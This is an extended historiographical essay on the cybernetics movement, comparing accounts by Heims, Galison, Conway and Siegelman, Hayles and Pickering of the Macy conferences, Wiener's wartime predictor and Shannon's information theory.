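# Histories and Critiques of the Cybernetics Movement, from Heims and Galison to Kline and Rid

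## What cybernetics was, and Heims's history of the Macy conferences

Cybernetics was the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback, communication and control in animals and machines. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the name in 1947 from the Greek word for steersman and introduced it to the public in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. He and his colleagues thought the same principles governed a gun that tracks an aircraft and a hand that reaches for a glass, and some hoped to extend them to whole societies. The word was fashionable for about twenty years and had lost most of its scientific standing by the 1970s, though "feedback" and the prefix "cyber-" remained in everyday use. Historians still argue over how much the movement owed to the Second World War and whether it was ever a single science.

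In feedback, a system's output returns as an input, so that the system can correct its own behaviour. The usual example is a household thermostat. If it is set to 20 degrees, a sensor switches the furnace on when the room falls below 20 and off once the air has warmed. Causation is circular here, because the furnace changes the temperature and the temperature controls the furnace. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the error.

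Negative feedback doesn't always work smoothly. Radiators stay hot after the furnace stops, so the room overshoots its target temperature. If the delay is long and the correction strong, the temperature can swing around the target without settling. Wiener gave a chapter of his book to feedback and oscillation. In positive feedback, the output pushes the error further in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Most people now use "positive feedback" to mean praise, and Müller (2008), in *Zur Geschichte der Kybernetik*, an overview of the field's history in an Austrian history journal, gives it as an example of a technical term whose meaning lay speakers have reversed.

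The movement's other central idea was a measure of information, which Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published in 1948. Information in Shannon's sense is the amount of uncertainty a message removes, whatever the message means. If a source can send several messages, each with its own probability p, the average information per message, in bits, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

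where the sum runs over all the possible messages. Take a coin toss as the source. With a fair coin each outcome has probability 0.5, and log₂ 0.5 is −1, so H = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit, the content of one yes-or-no answer between equally likely options. Now take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. News of heads removes little uncertainty (about 0.15 bit) and news of tails removes a lot (about 3.32 bits), but tails is rare, and the weighted average comes to about 0.47 bit. In practical terms, a good code could store a thousand tosses of the second coin in roughly 470 binary digits. Nothing in the calculation depends on what the toss decides, which suited telephone engineers and troubled people whose subject was meaning.

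### From war work to decline

Wiener came to feedback through war work, begun in 1940, on predicting the flight of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. Accounts of cybernetics usually treat two papers from 1943 as its starting point. In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow described purposeful behaviour in terms of feedback. In the other paper, the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the young mathematician Walter Pitts showed that networks of idealised nerve cells could carry out logical operations. McCulloch chaired the ten Macy conferences on cybernetics, which ran from 1946 to 1953. Wiener's book came out halfway through the series and, to his surprise, became a scientific bestseller.

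During the 1950s and 1960s the vocabulary of cybernetics spread to management, biology, psychiatry and the arts. In England the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had already built the homeostat, which Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes as an analog computer of four connected units that together resisted outside disturbances. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist, founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958. Much of second-order cybernetics, a later strand that treats the observer as part of the system, came from that laboratory.

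In *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, Malapi-Nelson (2015) says writers usually blame the collapse of cybernetics on outside causes such as lost funding. Müller thinks money was only part of the cause. By the mid-1970s cyberneticians no longer agreed on what their subject was, and a compendium that von Foerster and his students compiled in 1974 contained four quite different definitions of it. Müller also objects to the common view that cybernetics died around 1970, since people still practise it under that name.

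Seven accounts published from 1991 to 2016 contain much of the argument about this history. Their writers come from different fields. Steve Heims was a former physicist, Peter Galison is a historian of physics, N. Katherine Hayles is a literary scholar, Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman are journalists, Andrew Pickering is a sociologist of science, Ronald Kline is a historian of technology, and Thomas Rid is a scholar of war and security.

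| Account | Date | People covered | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heims, *The Cybernetics Group* | 1991 | Macy participants, chiefly the social scientists | Conference proceedings, participants' writings, talks with survivors |
| Galison, "The Ontology of the Enemy" | 1994 | Wiener and Bigelow | Wartime reports and letters |
| Hayles, *How We Became Posthuman* | 1999 | Macy participants, Wiener, later theorists | Conference transcripts, scientific writings, novels |
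| Conway and Siegelman, *Dark Hero of the Information Age* | 2005 (issued December 2004) | Wiener, his family and colleagues | Interviews, letters, Wiener's papers |
| Pickering, *The Cybernetic Brain* | 2010 | Ashby and other British cyberneticians | Publications, notebooks, machines |
| Kline, *The Cybernetics Moment* | 2015 | Wiener, Shannon and those who took up their ideas | Archives, professional journals, the press |
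| Rid, *Rise of the Machines* | 2016 | Engineers, soldiers, counterculture figures, hackers | Military documents, interviews, popular writing |

### The ten meetings

The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, whose main business was medical research, paid for the conferences. Frank Fremont-Smith, who ran them for the foundation, wanted specialists from different disciplines to talk to one another, and he told the first gathering in March 1946 that every such group was an experiment. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary*, a meeting-by-meeting digest compiled from Heims and later historians, lists twenty-one regular members at that first meeting, among them the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Each later meeting added a few guests. All but the last meeting took place at a New York hotel.

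In the opening session, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke on digital computers and the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó on the nervous system. Wiener and Rosenblueth followed with self-regulating machines and purposive behaviour. Then Bateson distinguished learning from learning to learn and asked whether a computer could do either. The group changed the title of the series twice before von Foerster, who joined in 1949, proposed using Wiener's word, "cybernetics". According to von Foerster, Wiener was so moved that he left the room to hide his tears.

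The members never settled some of their arguments. The neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard said in 1946 that the brain works more by continuous (analog) quantities than by discrete (digital) ones. He was still saying so in 1950, when he also complained that the group had grown overconfident and was getting too much publicity. In 1951 the British physicist Donald MacKay tried to include meaning in the definition of information, but the members who preferred to leave it out mostly prevailed. Wiener and von Neumann had both stopped coming by then. McCulloch had to summarise what ten meetings had agreed on, and the most notable thing he could report was that the members had got to know one another and learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

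### Heims's second plan

Almost nobody had treated these meetings as a historical subject before Steve Joshua Heims's *The Cybernetics Group* (1991). Heims writes in the preface that he was a physicist during the Vietnam War and wanted a broader view of where postwar science had gone when he came across the published proceedings. The group was too large for him to take on at first, so he wrote a book about two of its members, von Neumann and Wiener. When he returned to the rest, he focused on the researchers in psychology, anthropology, sociology and psychiatry, and left aside the engineers, biologists and mathematicians. He warns that he had never practised any of the fields he was writing about.

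Heims first took a conventional approach. He contacted as many participants as he could, though most had died, and read their published work as contributions to progress in their own disciplines. "But it didn't work," he writes. Much of the social science did not convince him as science "in any traditional sense", some of it seemed only superficially scientific, and the chapters did not form a coherent whole. He put the manuscript away for a few years.

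Heims replaced his original plan with one that drew on changing practices among historians and sociologists of science. He now studied whole fields, and in particular the elite groups within them, rather than each person's contributions. Members of such a group share assumptions about what is valid and what is worth doing, and these assumptions shape the field, including who gets funding and what gets published. Conversations therefore become useful evidence, because even a remark that adds nothing to psychology can reveal what kind of explanation the participants would accept. The new plan also let Heims use the material that had made the old one unworkable, since he could study how colleagues received a psychiatrist's theory without first deciding whether it was good science.

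Heims's treatment of Gestalt psychology is an example of his method. Gestalt psychologists held that people perceive organised wholes, such as a melody or a face, rather than assembling them from separate sensations. Heims devoted two chapters, under the title "Gestalten Go to Bits", to how the school fared at the conferences. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' account, the psychologist Heinrich Klüver said at the first meeting that his discipline had no good model of how the brain perceives form. At the second, the members tried and failed to define "Gestalt" and the related term "field", and agreed to wait until Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of the school, could explain them in person. Bateson and the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop wrote privately to McCulloch to question whether it was wise to give Köhler so much attention.

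Köhler attended in October 1947. Pitts and McCulloch attacked his field theory as having no empirical basis, and a long dispute followed over whether the brain works by continuous fields or by discrete coded signals. Molly Harrower, a psychologist trained in the Gestalt school, was so upset by his reception that she threatened to resign, and she had left the group by 1949. Alex Bavelas, a social psychologist, joined in 1948 as an adherent of the Gestalt approach. By 1951 he was presenting experiments on small-group communication in more abstract terms, close to those of information theory.

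In 1947 no experiment had yet decided between Köhler and his critics. The critics shared a standard, held by the group's most forceful members, that an explanation of mind should specify a mechanism with definite parts. Their own models did not obviously meet the empirical demand they made of Köhler. Klüver complained in 1950 that McCulloch's digital models were as useless as field theory for explaining how anyone sees, and at the last meeting McCulloch reported strong arguments against his and Pitts's account of how nerve networks recognise shapes and chords. So the episode fits Heims's picture well. The argument is weaker when extended to Bavelas. He may have changed his vocabulary to please the group or because the new terms suited his experiments, and the order of events is compatible with both.

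Heims's own background also complicates his method. The natural scientists in the group he studied found the social scientists insufficiently scientific, and Heims, a physicist, acknowledges in the preface that his first reaction was much the same. He was therefore a less detached observer of the quarrel than his second plan might suggest.

### What the critics found

The most basic difficulty for historians is that the first five meetings left no published proceedings. For the first three, they have a summary that McCulloch circulated afterwards, fragments of crude recordings, and Mead's notes in a private shorthand that nobody else can read. The tenth volume was to print papers without the discussions, because an assistant editor, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, thought the talk so empty that he threatened to resign if it appeared. Only the sixth to ninth meetings have full published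 discussions. Köhler visited the fourth, so the best case for a method built on conversation comes from a meeting with no published transcript, and historians have to piece it together from letters and memories.

Memories are a risky substitute for records of the meetings. Max Delbrück, a physicist turned geneticist, attended the fifth meeting because von Neumann wanted a geneticist in the group, and members expected him to join. He never returned. In the 1960s he told Heims that the meeting had been "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". The American Society for Cybernetics cautions that his verdict may have grown harsher over the intervening years, and that the organisers had given the first day to language, a poor introduction for a geneticist. His absence afterwards is solid evidence that the group failed to recruit him, but his remark is much less reliable as a description of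 the meeting.

Heims also chose to cover the series unevenly. The society's *History of Cybernetics* still calls his book the best single source of historical data on the period. For what he left out, it refers readers to David Mindell's *Between Human and Machine* (2002) on the engineers, and to *The Mechanization of the Mind* (2000), by the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, on the descent of cognitive science from the conferences. Dupuy sorted the discussions of all ten meetings by topic, counting each presentation and the debate around it as one unit. Of roughly 54 units, seventeen dealt with the logic machine as a model for brain and computer, eleven with human and social communication, and seven with neurosis and mental illness. By Dupuy's own categories, the last two subjects, which were closest to the people Heims focused on, made up about a third of the programme.

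That bears on Müller's objection. He credits Heims with establishing how central the conferences were, which earlier accounts had not done adequately. But he takes Heims to present the group's activity as work towards a "Design for Postwar America", and he finds that the published texts support this only in part. In his reading, the members were far more often checking and extending their own theoretical tools. Dupuy's tally supports this reading. Two things soften the criticism, though. First, Müller cites the five published volumes, which begin in 1949, but some of the clearest evidence of social ambition dates from 1946, when Bateson organised a separate meeting so that social scientists, including the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton, could hear Wiener and von Neumann. Second, the title of Heims's 1993 paperback, *Constructing a Social Science for Postwar America*, describes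 an attempt to remake social science, which is a narrower aim than designing a society.

Other readers have been more struck by Heims's hostility to the cyberneticians' work. Fredrikzon (2021), in *Cybernetics*, a review of the reissued transactions, describes Heims as ultimately very critical of the movement, which Heims thought had distorted and oversimplified fields where it lacked the tools to contribute. Claus Pias, the German media historian who edited the reissue, focuses on the debate about the analog and the digital in the same volumes, and concludes that all the group's models depended on digital operation. He does not contest Heims's arguments in detail. Hayles (1992), in *Trusting the Material*, reviewed Heims's book for *History of the Human Sciences*, and seven years later she devoted a chapter of her own book to the same conferences. The transcripts contain enough material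 to support all of these histories, but not to establish which topic mattered most.

Where a transcript exists, it can establish who raised an objection, who answered and which subjects kept returning, but it is a poor guide to what participants understood. In a 1976 interview quoted in the History of Anthropology Review, Mead and Bateson complained that the social psychologist Kurt Lewin had misunderstood "feedback" at the conferences. They said he left thinking it meant telling a group afterwards what had happened to it, and spread the word in that sense. Lewin died shortly before the third meeting, so any misunderstanding must date from 1946, and the only evidence quoted is what Mead and Bateson remembered thirty years later.

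## Wiener's war work and private life: Galison, Conway and Siegelman

Two of the seven accounts explain the character and fate of cybernetics more through Wiener's life than through the Macy group. In "The Ontology of the Enemy" (1994), Peter Galison used Wiener's wartime reports and letters to work out where the ideas came from. An ontology is an account of what kinds of things exist and how they behave, and Galison's title refers to the kind of thing Wiener took an enemy pilot to be. Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, in *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, relied heavily on family testimony to explain why the movement broke up.

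### The anti-aircraft predictor

In September 1940, with German air raids on Britain at their peak, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and offered his services. He took up the problem of timing anti-aircraft fire. In *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview that shares its title with the article, Najafi and Galison (2003) explain that a shell could take 20 seconds to reach a bomber. A gunner who aimed at the plane's present position would miss, and one who assumed it would fly straight would also miss if the pilot swerved.

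Wiener wanted radar to follow the plane and record its recent path. His device would then use statistical regularities in that path to forecast where the plane would be when the shell arrived. It began each run with no data and collected data on the movements of one particular pilot. The annotation site Hypothesis (2022) reproduces long passages of Galison's 1994 article, including an account of the first trial, in November 1940. No circuit existed yet, so Wiener simulated one on Bush's differential analyser, a mechanical computer, and tested it on four simple flight paths, two straight and two curved.

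Real pilots fly less regularly, and Wiener and Bigelow needed a way to simulate one in the laboratory. The Los Angeles Review of Books describes a darkened MIT classroom where one spot of light moved automatically while a person tried to track it with another. The experimenters made the target move quickly across the wall and built a delay into the control stick, because a pilot's bodily sense of motion often conflicts with what he sees. One operator's record was a poor guide to another's, but each operator was very consistent with his own earlier performance, so the predictor had to be fitted to each pilot separately.

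Wiener also needed a definition of a good forecast. Imagine several flight paths that coincide until time t and then separate. To forecast two seconds ahead, take the position xᵢ that each plane actually reaches at t + 2 and choose the point p that makes

Σ (p − xᵢ)²

as small as possible. The answer is the average of the positions. Suppose three planes end up 100, 120 and 170 metres further along a line. The best forecast is 130 metres, with a total squared error of 900 + 100 + 1,600 = 2,600. A forecast of 120 metres, where one of the planes really is, does worse at 2,900. So the best forecast can be a place where there is no plane. This does little harm while the possible paths stay close together, but after 20 seconds of free manoeuvre they may be far apart, and the average may be a patch of empty sky.

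On 1 July 1942 Wiener and Bigelow demonstrated their predictor to Warren Weaver, who headed the government's research on aiming guns, and the mathematician George Stibitz. In his record of the day, which Galison's article quotes, Stibitz was both enthusiastic and worried. He found the predictor "positively uncanny" at a lead of one second, and Weaver threatened to bring a hacksaw next time and cut through the table legs to look for hidden wires. But the predictor's limit was two seconds, and Weaver couldn't yet decide whether he had seen "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

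Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor was useless, at least during the Second World War. Wiener reported that he could not fully separate the effects of bad tracking, of only ten seconds of usable flight path, and of the pilot's chance to change course while the shell was in the air, though he was convinced the last mattered most. Data from tens or hundreds of flights might have helped, but processing them would have tied up the country's computing facilities. Weaver's section did not renew the contract because it judged the work not practical enough, according to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, a paper on wartime mathematicians.

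Some later descriptions make the project sound far more successful. MIT Technology Review's *Cybernought* (2005) credits Wiener with equations that could turn radar data into a forecast and automatically aim a gun. The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville, reviewing *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, concluded from the book that Wiener's predictions were about ten times as accurate as those of the Bell device that went into service. The 1942 record does not rule out better accuracy at very short lead times, but a gun crew needed predictions up to 20 seconds ahead, and Wiener never came close to that.

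### From pilot to purpose

Galison's argument depends on the predictor having seemed, for a second or two, to predict what a person was about to do. It doesn't require the predictor to have hit anything.

The gunner on the ground could observe only the plane's motion, not the pilot. If the plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, it made no difference whether the wind, the aircraft's design or the pilot caused it. Wiener therefore treated pilot and plane together as a black box, a system described only by its inputs and outputs. More specifically, he treated them as a servomechanism, a device that uses feedback to bring its output to a target. A pilot who tries to fly straight through exploding shells keeps correcting his course, always slightly late, and his corrections form a pattern.

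Wiener then described the Allied gunner in the same way. The gunner too had delays, between deciding and acting and between moving the controls and seeing the gun turn. Someone could have asked him what he was thinking, but the answer would not have entered the mathematics. In a passage that Galison quotes, Wiener gave a modest reason for this. He looked for mechanical analogues of both men because engineers understood the mechanical side of gun-pointing much better than anyone understood the psychology, and a single theory needed a single kind of component.

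Galison thinks much followed from this convenience. Once the same description fitted friend and foe, Wiener extended it to the heart and the body's sense of its own movement, then to human intention in general, and finally to nature. Stibitz's diary is the best evidence for the early part of this sequence. On the day of the demonstration, Stibitz noted Wiener's remark that the equipment was probably among the closest mechanical approaches yet made to physiological behaviour. By November 1944 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring was offering Wiener an initial list of fourteen mental functions to match with circuits. Because these documents were written at the time, they are much stronger evidence than Wiener's later recollections would be. They establish that he connected his work on the gun problem with the nervous system while that work was still under way. They can't show that he would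 have missed the connection without that work, and Galison told Najafi that as a historian he would never make that kind of claim.

Wiener's enemy differs from two others that Galison finds in Allied writing of the period. Some commanders and soldiers spoke of the Japanese as vermin, and bomber crews high above a city hardly pictured the people below. Wiener's enemy was a rational and skilled opponent, much like the engineers working against him, and was hidden only by distance, speed and metal.

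Wiener later distinguished two kinds of opponent, which he called devils. The Manichaean devil is determined to win and will bluff or change tactics to do it. The Augustinian devil is chance and disorder. Nature, Wiener's usual example of the second, may be hard to understand but does not change its rules to outwit the scientist. Galison groups cybernetics with game theory and operations research, the mathematical study of military efficiency, as "Manichean sciences".

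That label suits game theory, which von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern designed for opponents who bluff. It suits the predictor less well. Wiener assumed that a man under stress repeats himself, and his statistics did not allow for a pilot who knew about the machine and flew to defeat it. He therefore modelled a Manichaean enemy as an Augustinian one. Wiener himself blamed the failure on the enemy's ability to change course, which fits this reading. Galison is convincing when he says that the gun problem led Wiener to blur people and machines, but less convincing when he describes the result as a science of moves and countermoves.

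### Taylor's clock and roulette wheel

Wiener and Bigelow first published the general idea in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The three proposed studying any object through its inputs and outputs, leaving its internal structure aside. They divided behaviour into active, where the object supplies the energy for its own output, and passive, where it doesn't. They divided active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. They called an act purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

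Under this scheme, a torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful, but a clock is not, because its movement has no final state to reach. Nor is a roulette wheel, which is designed to have no purpose. Rosenblueth and his co-authors added that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some point. They allowed that these signals may stop before the behaviour ends, as when a frog strikes at a fly too quickly to correct its aim.

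Their most persuasive example came from medicine. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, may look normal at rest. When he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. A machine with badly damped feedback overshoots its target in the same way, and the three men suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. Physiologists could test that suggestion, but the three men called their own definition of purpose relatively vague and "operationally largely meaningless".

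Richard Taylor, a young philosopher at Brown University, attacked them at this point in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He turned the 1943 paper's own examples of purposelessness against it. A clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve has reached a final condition with a definite correlation in time to another event, so he saw nothing to stop anyone from interpreting the breakdown as its goal. He asked whether a roulette wheel with a lead weight fixed to its rim would also have a purpose. He argued that a guided missile would be no less self-regulating if it slid along a taut wire to its target, and that "target-seeking" was only a metaphor. Taylor also thought that intentions and desires were real whether or not science could measure them, and that an account that left them out was not an account of purpose.

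Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in October with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They accepted that a weighted roulette wheel was purposeful, but distinguished it from a guided missile because the wheel is passive and the missile active. They also asked readers to imagine a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They thought the analysis of the car's behaviour would not differ in any important way if mechanical sense organs were steering instead of a driver, and held that humans and machines do not differ as objects of scientific enquiry. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback, uses the car passage as its epigraph.

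The concession about the wheel weakened Rosenblueth and Wiener's position more than they seem to have noticed. In 1943 they had classed purposeful behaviour as a kind of active behaviour, so a passive wheel could not have a purpose at all. They would have done better to rely on negative feedback. That criterion excludes the broken clock, which corrects nothing, but the wheel remains a hard case because gravity also pushes it back towards its resting point. An engineer designing a crash barrier could ignore who or what was steering the car, but a court trying the driver could not. Taylor's complaint about inner states therefore survived the reply.

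Galison reads the exchange historically. In 1942 it made sense to treat a man in an aircraft as part of a machine, because nobody on the ground had access to his mind. By 1950 Wiener still held this view but no longer tied it to the battlefield. This history explains why the view came easily to him and to engineers with the same experience. It explains the view itself less well, because others had reached it in peacetime. Behaviourist psychologists had already tried to do without mental states, and in 1917 the philosopher R. B. Perry published a very similar account of purpose, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples.

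### How much the war explains

Galison made his strongest claim in the 1994 article, where he wrote that the meaning cybernetic machines had acquired was "indissolubly tied to their genealogy" and that understanding it required going back to the pilot as servomechanism. He was partly addressing contemporaries in the humanities. The theorist Donna Haraway had taken up the cyborg, a being part organism and part machine, as a liberating image that escaped old ideas of natural male and female roles. Galison doubted that she could separate the cyborg from its associations with weapons and opponents.

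Nine years later, Galison was more guarded. He told Najafi that Bateson was trying to understand the dynamics of society, not to kill people with torpedoes. He now rejected the idea that people can borrow any element of a movement without its context, but also the idea that they always adopt the whole movement. Concentration-camp research contributed to the design of life jackets, he said, but a person who puts one on does not invoke Nazism. His thesis was reduced to a caution that those who adopt cybernetics get more than a blurred line between human and machine. This is much easier to defend than "indissolubly", but much harder to test, because he does not specify which associations will persist or for whom.

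Andrew Pickering, who traces the roots of British cybernetics to psychiatry in *The Cybernetic Brain*, calls the objection to cybernetics' military origins a "doctrine of original sin". He writes, in a line quoted by the review *Cybernetics in Action*, that sciences "are not tainted forever by the moral circumstances of their birth". His British evidence limits Galison's story, because Ashby came to the subject from clinical work, but it does not change the account of Wiener. The word "sin" also leaves out part of Galison's argument, which was less about guilt than about habits of thought, particularly picturing other people as opponents whose next move one has to guess.

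Mindell (2002), in *Between Human and Machine*, traces the theoretical and practical foundations of cybernetics to work between the two world wars on naval gunnery control and at the instrument maker Sperry, Bell Laboratories and MIT. Haigh (2003), in a review of the book, notes that Wiener's own history of feedback left out much of this work. Asaro points to James Watt's older steam-engine governor and to Harry Nyquist's 1932 theory of feedback in amplifiers. This evidence counts against Wiener as the originator of feedback engineering, but much less against a military origin, since aiming naval guns is also military work. The telephone amplifier and the steam engine are better counterexamples to a military origin.

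Galison had anticipated them. Governors and thermostats had existed for a long time without starting a movement, and he argued that only weapons could have started one. He also pointed out that the American radar programme alone cost two billion dollars, and that thousands of engineers and scientists came out of the war used to black boxes and feedback, so they understood at once what Wiener was talking about. I think this is the strongest part of his case, because it explains why Wiener found an audience in 1948 without relying on any permanent essence of cybernetics.

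After the atomic bombings, Wiener wrote of an "acute attack of conscience" and considered giving up science because he saw no way to publish without letting his inventions reach the wrong hands. He refused military work during the Cold War.

### *Dark Hero* and the break of 1951

Galison's documents show some of the strain Wiener was under during the war. He worked frantically, often on the stimulant Benzedrine, and quarrelled with a patent attorney and with MIT's Radiation Laboratory. Conway and Siegelman made that strain one of their subjects. They used new material from Wiener's daughters, Barbara and Peggy, which became public after the death of their mother, Margaret, and interviewed surviving colleagues, including the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin.

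Conway and Siegelman begin with Wiener's father, Leo, a Harvard professor of Slavic languages who set out to produce a prodigy, and Norbert had a doctorate at eighteen. The biographers trace his later depressions and his suspicion of powerful institutions to this upbringing. Wiener's autobiography supports their account. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, he writes that Leo's claims in the press conveyed to the public that "my failures were my own but my successes were my ...".

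The evidence about the break with McCulloch is thinner. Wiener abruptly cut off all contact with McCulloch and his group at MIT in 1951. Conway and Siegelman argue that Margaret Wiener caused the break. She disliked McCulloch's drinking, his politics and his free way of living, and feared that his company would worsen her husband's depression. According to their book, *Dark Hero*, she told Wiener that young men in the group had behaved improperly towards one of the couple's daughters years earlier. Lettvin regarded the accusation as a lie. Brown (2006), reviewing the book in *Physics Today*, finds the argument compelling. Glanville reports that he had heard people dispute the account, but he doesn't say what they believed instead.

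The daughters lived in the house, so they are good witnesses to what their mother said and how she treated her husband's friends. But they were estranged from her, and she was no longer alive to answer. Lettvin knew the accused men well, but he belonged to their circle and had a motive to defend them. All of them were looking back about half a century. Their agreement makes it likely that an accusation played some part in the break, but they could not observe why Wiener acted on it, apparently without hearing the other side. He had quarrelled with colleagues before. A letter from 1951 in which he explained himself would be better evidence of his reasons than later interviews.

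Conway and Siegelman go further and argue that the break ended cybernetics as a unified field. They say it devastated McCulloch's team, which gave up developing Wiener's ideas. The reviews are not much help in judging this claim. Brown repeats it without testing it, and his main criticism is that the book loses its focus once Margaret drops out of the story. A column in MIT Technology Review is much harsher and calls the biographers "unable to think deeply or write well", but it otherwise covers Wiener's career and never discusses the break.

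The dates are a problem for Conway and Siegelman's claim. McCulloch chaired the Macy conferences for two more years, and most of the subject's spread into other fields came later. Conway and Siegelman could reply that they mean the field's unity, not its popularity. But that reply requires the field to have been unified, and the Macy members had disagreed about basic questions since 1946. McCulloch's own work did not decline either. Abraham (2016), in *Rebel Genius*, a study of his scientific life, presents the move to MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics as widening the relevance of his work through new mathematical and theoretical ways of studying the brain.

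The book also gives a second explanation, that Wiener's hostility to business and government left cybernetics without a place in the establishment. Glanville still finds the story "too simple and too unitary" and adds two other causes. The first is that many cyberneticians took little care of their subject, like builders who leave a box of tools on a site and are surprised to find it empty the next day. The second, which he takes from the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby, is that the Mansfield Amendment, a restriction on American military research funding from around 1970, removed money on which the field had depended. Neither cause depends on the 1951 quarrel. The quarrel did separate Wiener from the group of brain researchers best placed to test his ideas about the nervous system, and he worked without them until his death in 1964.

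## Texts and machines as evidence: Hayles and Pickering

Galison, Conway and Siegelman asked where cybernetics came from and why it broke up, while N. Katherine Hayles and Andrew Pickering asked what its founders took a human being to be. For *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), Hayles read the Macy transcripts, Wiener's writings and much science fiction, and concluded that cybernetics had taught people to think of themselves as information. For *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), Pickering studied what a few British cyberneticians built, and reached nearly the opposite view.

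### How information lost its body

The roboticist Hans Moravec once imagined copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. His proposal makes sense only if a person is a pattern that stays the same whatever carries it. Moravec's book disturbed Hayles, who set out to learn "how information lost its body", as Murphy recounts in *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, a review of Hayles's own book.

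Her answer starts with Shannon's measure, which leaves out both the receiver and the meaning. If a hospital uses eight equally likely code words, each carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, even when the recipient has lost the code book. Shannon knew his measure left these out. *Boundary Disputes* (Hayles, 1994), which contains an early form of the book's argument, quotes his reply to Alex Bavelas's talk on group communication at the eighth Macy conference. Shannon said he did not see "too close a connection" between the engineers' notion of information and Bavelas's work.

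Donald MacKay, who spoke at the same meeting, wanted to measure the change a message makes in its receiver. He called Shannon's kind of information "selective", because it measures a choice from a set of possible messages, and added a "structural" kind that tells the receiver how to interpret a message. In Hayles's example, a joke falls flat and the speaker says, "That was a joke". The listener learns that messages can be jokes or serious statements, and has to reinterpret the earlier one. MacKay compared selective information to picking a folder from a file drawer, and structural information to adding another drawer.

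MacKay's definition is closer to what most people mean by being informed, but it is much harder to use. To measure information this way, an engineer needs a mathematical model of how the message affects the receiver's mind. Someone has to observe that mind, and a second person may then have to observe the observer, with no obvious place to stop. Shannon needed only the probabilities of the messages. Hayles thinks this is why Shannon's definition became the standard in the United States, while MacKay's remained fundamental to the British school of information theory.

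Shannon's theory also let telephone companies calculate how much traffic a line could carry, so ease of measurement is probably not the whole explanation. Hayles herself calls the decision to leave meaning out "appropriate and sensible" in its setting. She objects to what happened when others applied the definition to psychology and social science, and Shannon had misgivings about that too.

Hayles is less persuasive when she argues that Shannon's theory favours sameness over change. The theory treats anything that alters a message in transit as noise, and she connects this with the group's attachment to homeostasis, a system's ability to keep itself stable. But a line that copies messages exactly can carry news of a revolution as easily as news that nothing has happened. Shannon's measure also assigns zero bits to a message that was certain to come, so a completely predictable source conveys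 no information.

Hayles also finds the preference for stability in the machines that members brought to the meetings. Shannon showed a maze-solver, which the group nicknamed a rat. A sensing finger searched a grid of 25 squares for an electric jack and could remember which moves had worked. Sometimes the machine got stuck in a loop, which Shannon called "a vicious circle, or a singing condition". McCulloch and Pitts had already used "singing condition" for neuroses modelled in networks of nerve cells. The shared phrase is good evidence that members described people and machines in the same terms, as stable systems that fall ill when they start to loop.

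It is weaker evidence that the members confused the two. The editors of the conference volume wrote that anyone who wants to understand the organism should study it, not computers. Hayles replies that denying a likeness has the same effect as asserting one, since saying a chicken is not like a tractor still describes the chicken in terms of the tractor. If so, nothing the members could have said would count against her reading.

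Some members did want to bring the observer and the receiver back into the analysis. John Stroud, of the US Naval Electronic Laboratory, described a gunner between a radar set and a gun and asked what kind of machine had been put in the middle. Frank Fremont-Smith told him that the man is never only between two machines while someone is studying him, because the person studying him is another input. The psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie made similar points at such length that his presentations fill about a sixth of the published transcripts, more than anyone else's. He also infuriated colleagues by treating their objections as symptoms. Hayles thinks the link with psychoanalysis ended interest in reflexivity, her name for turning a system's rules or its observer back on the system, until later cyberneticians found a less personal form of it.

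### Three waves

Hayles divides the history of cybernetics into three waves. The dates below are those that Weiss, in *Posthuman Pleasures*, takes from the book.

| Wave | Central idea | Main figures | Fiction Hayles reads beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1960 | Homeostasis | Wiener, Shannon, McCulloch, von Neumann | Bernard Wolfe's *Limbo* |
| 1960–1980 | Reflexivity | Von Foerster, Humberto Maturana, Francisco Varela | Novels by Philip K. Dick |
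| 1980 onwards | Emergence: simple rules produce complex, unplanned behaviour | Researchers in artificial life | *Blood Music*, *Galatea 2.2*, *Snow Crash*, *Terminal Games* |

The second wave grew out of research on frog vision. Maturana, a Chilean biologist, helped show that a frog's visual system responds strongly to small, quick objects, such as flies, and hardly at all to large, slow ones. He came to believe that the outside world only triggers an organism's responses, and that the organism's own organisation determines what those responses are. With Varela he called living things autopoietic, or self-making, because their main activity is to keep producing their own organisation.

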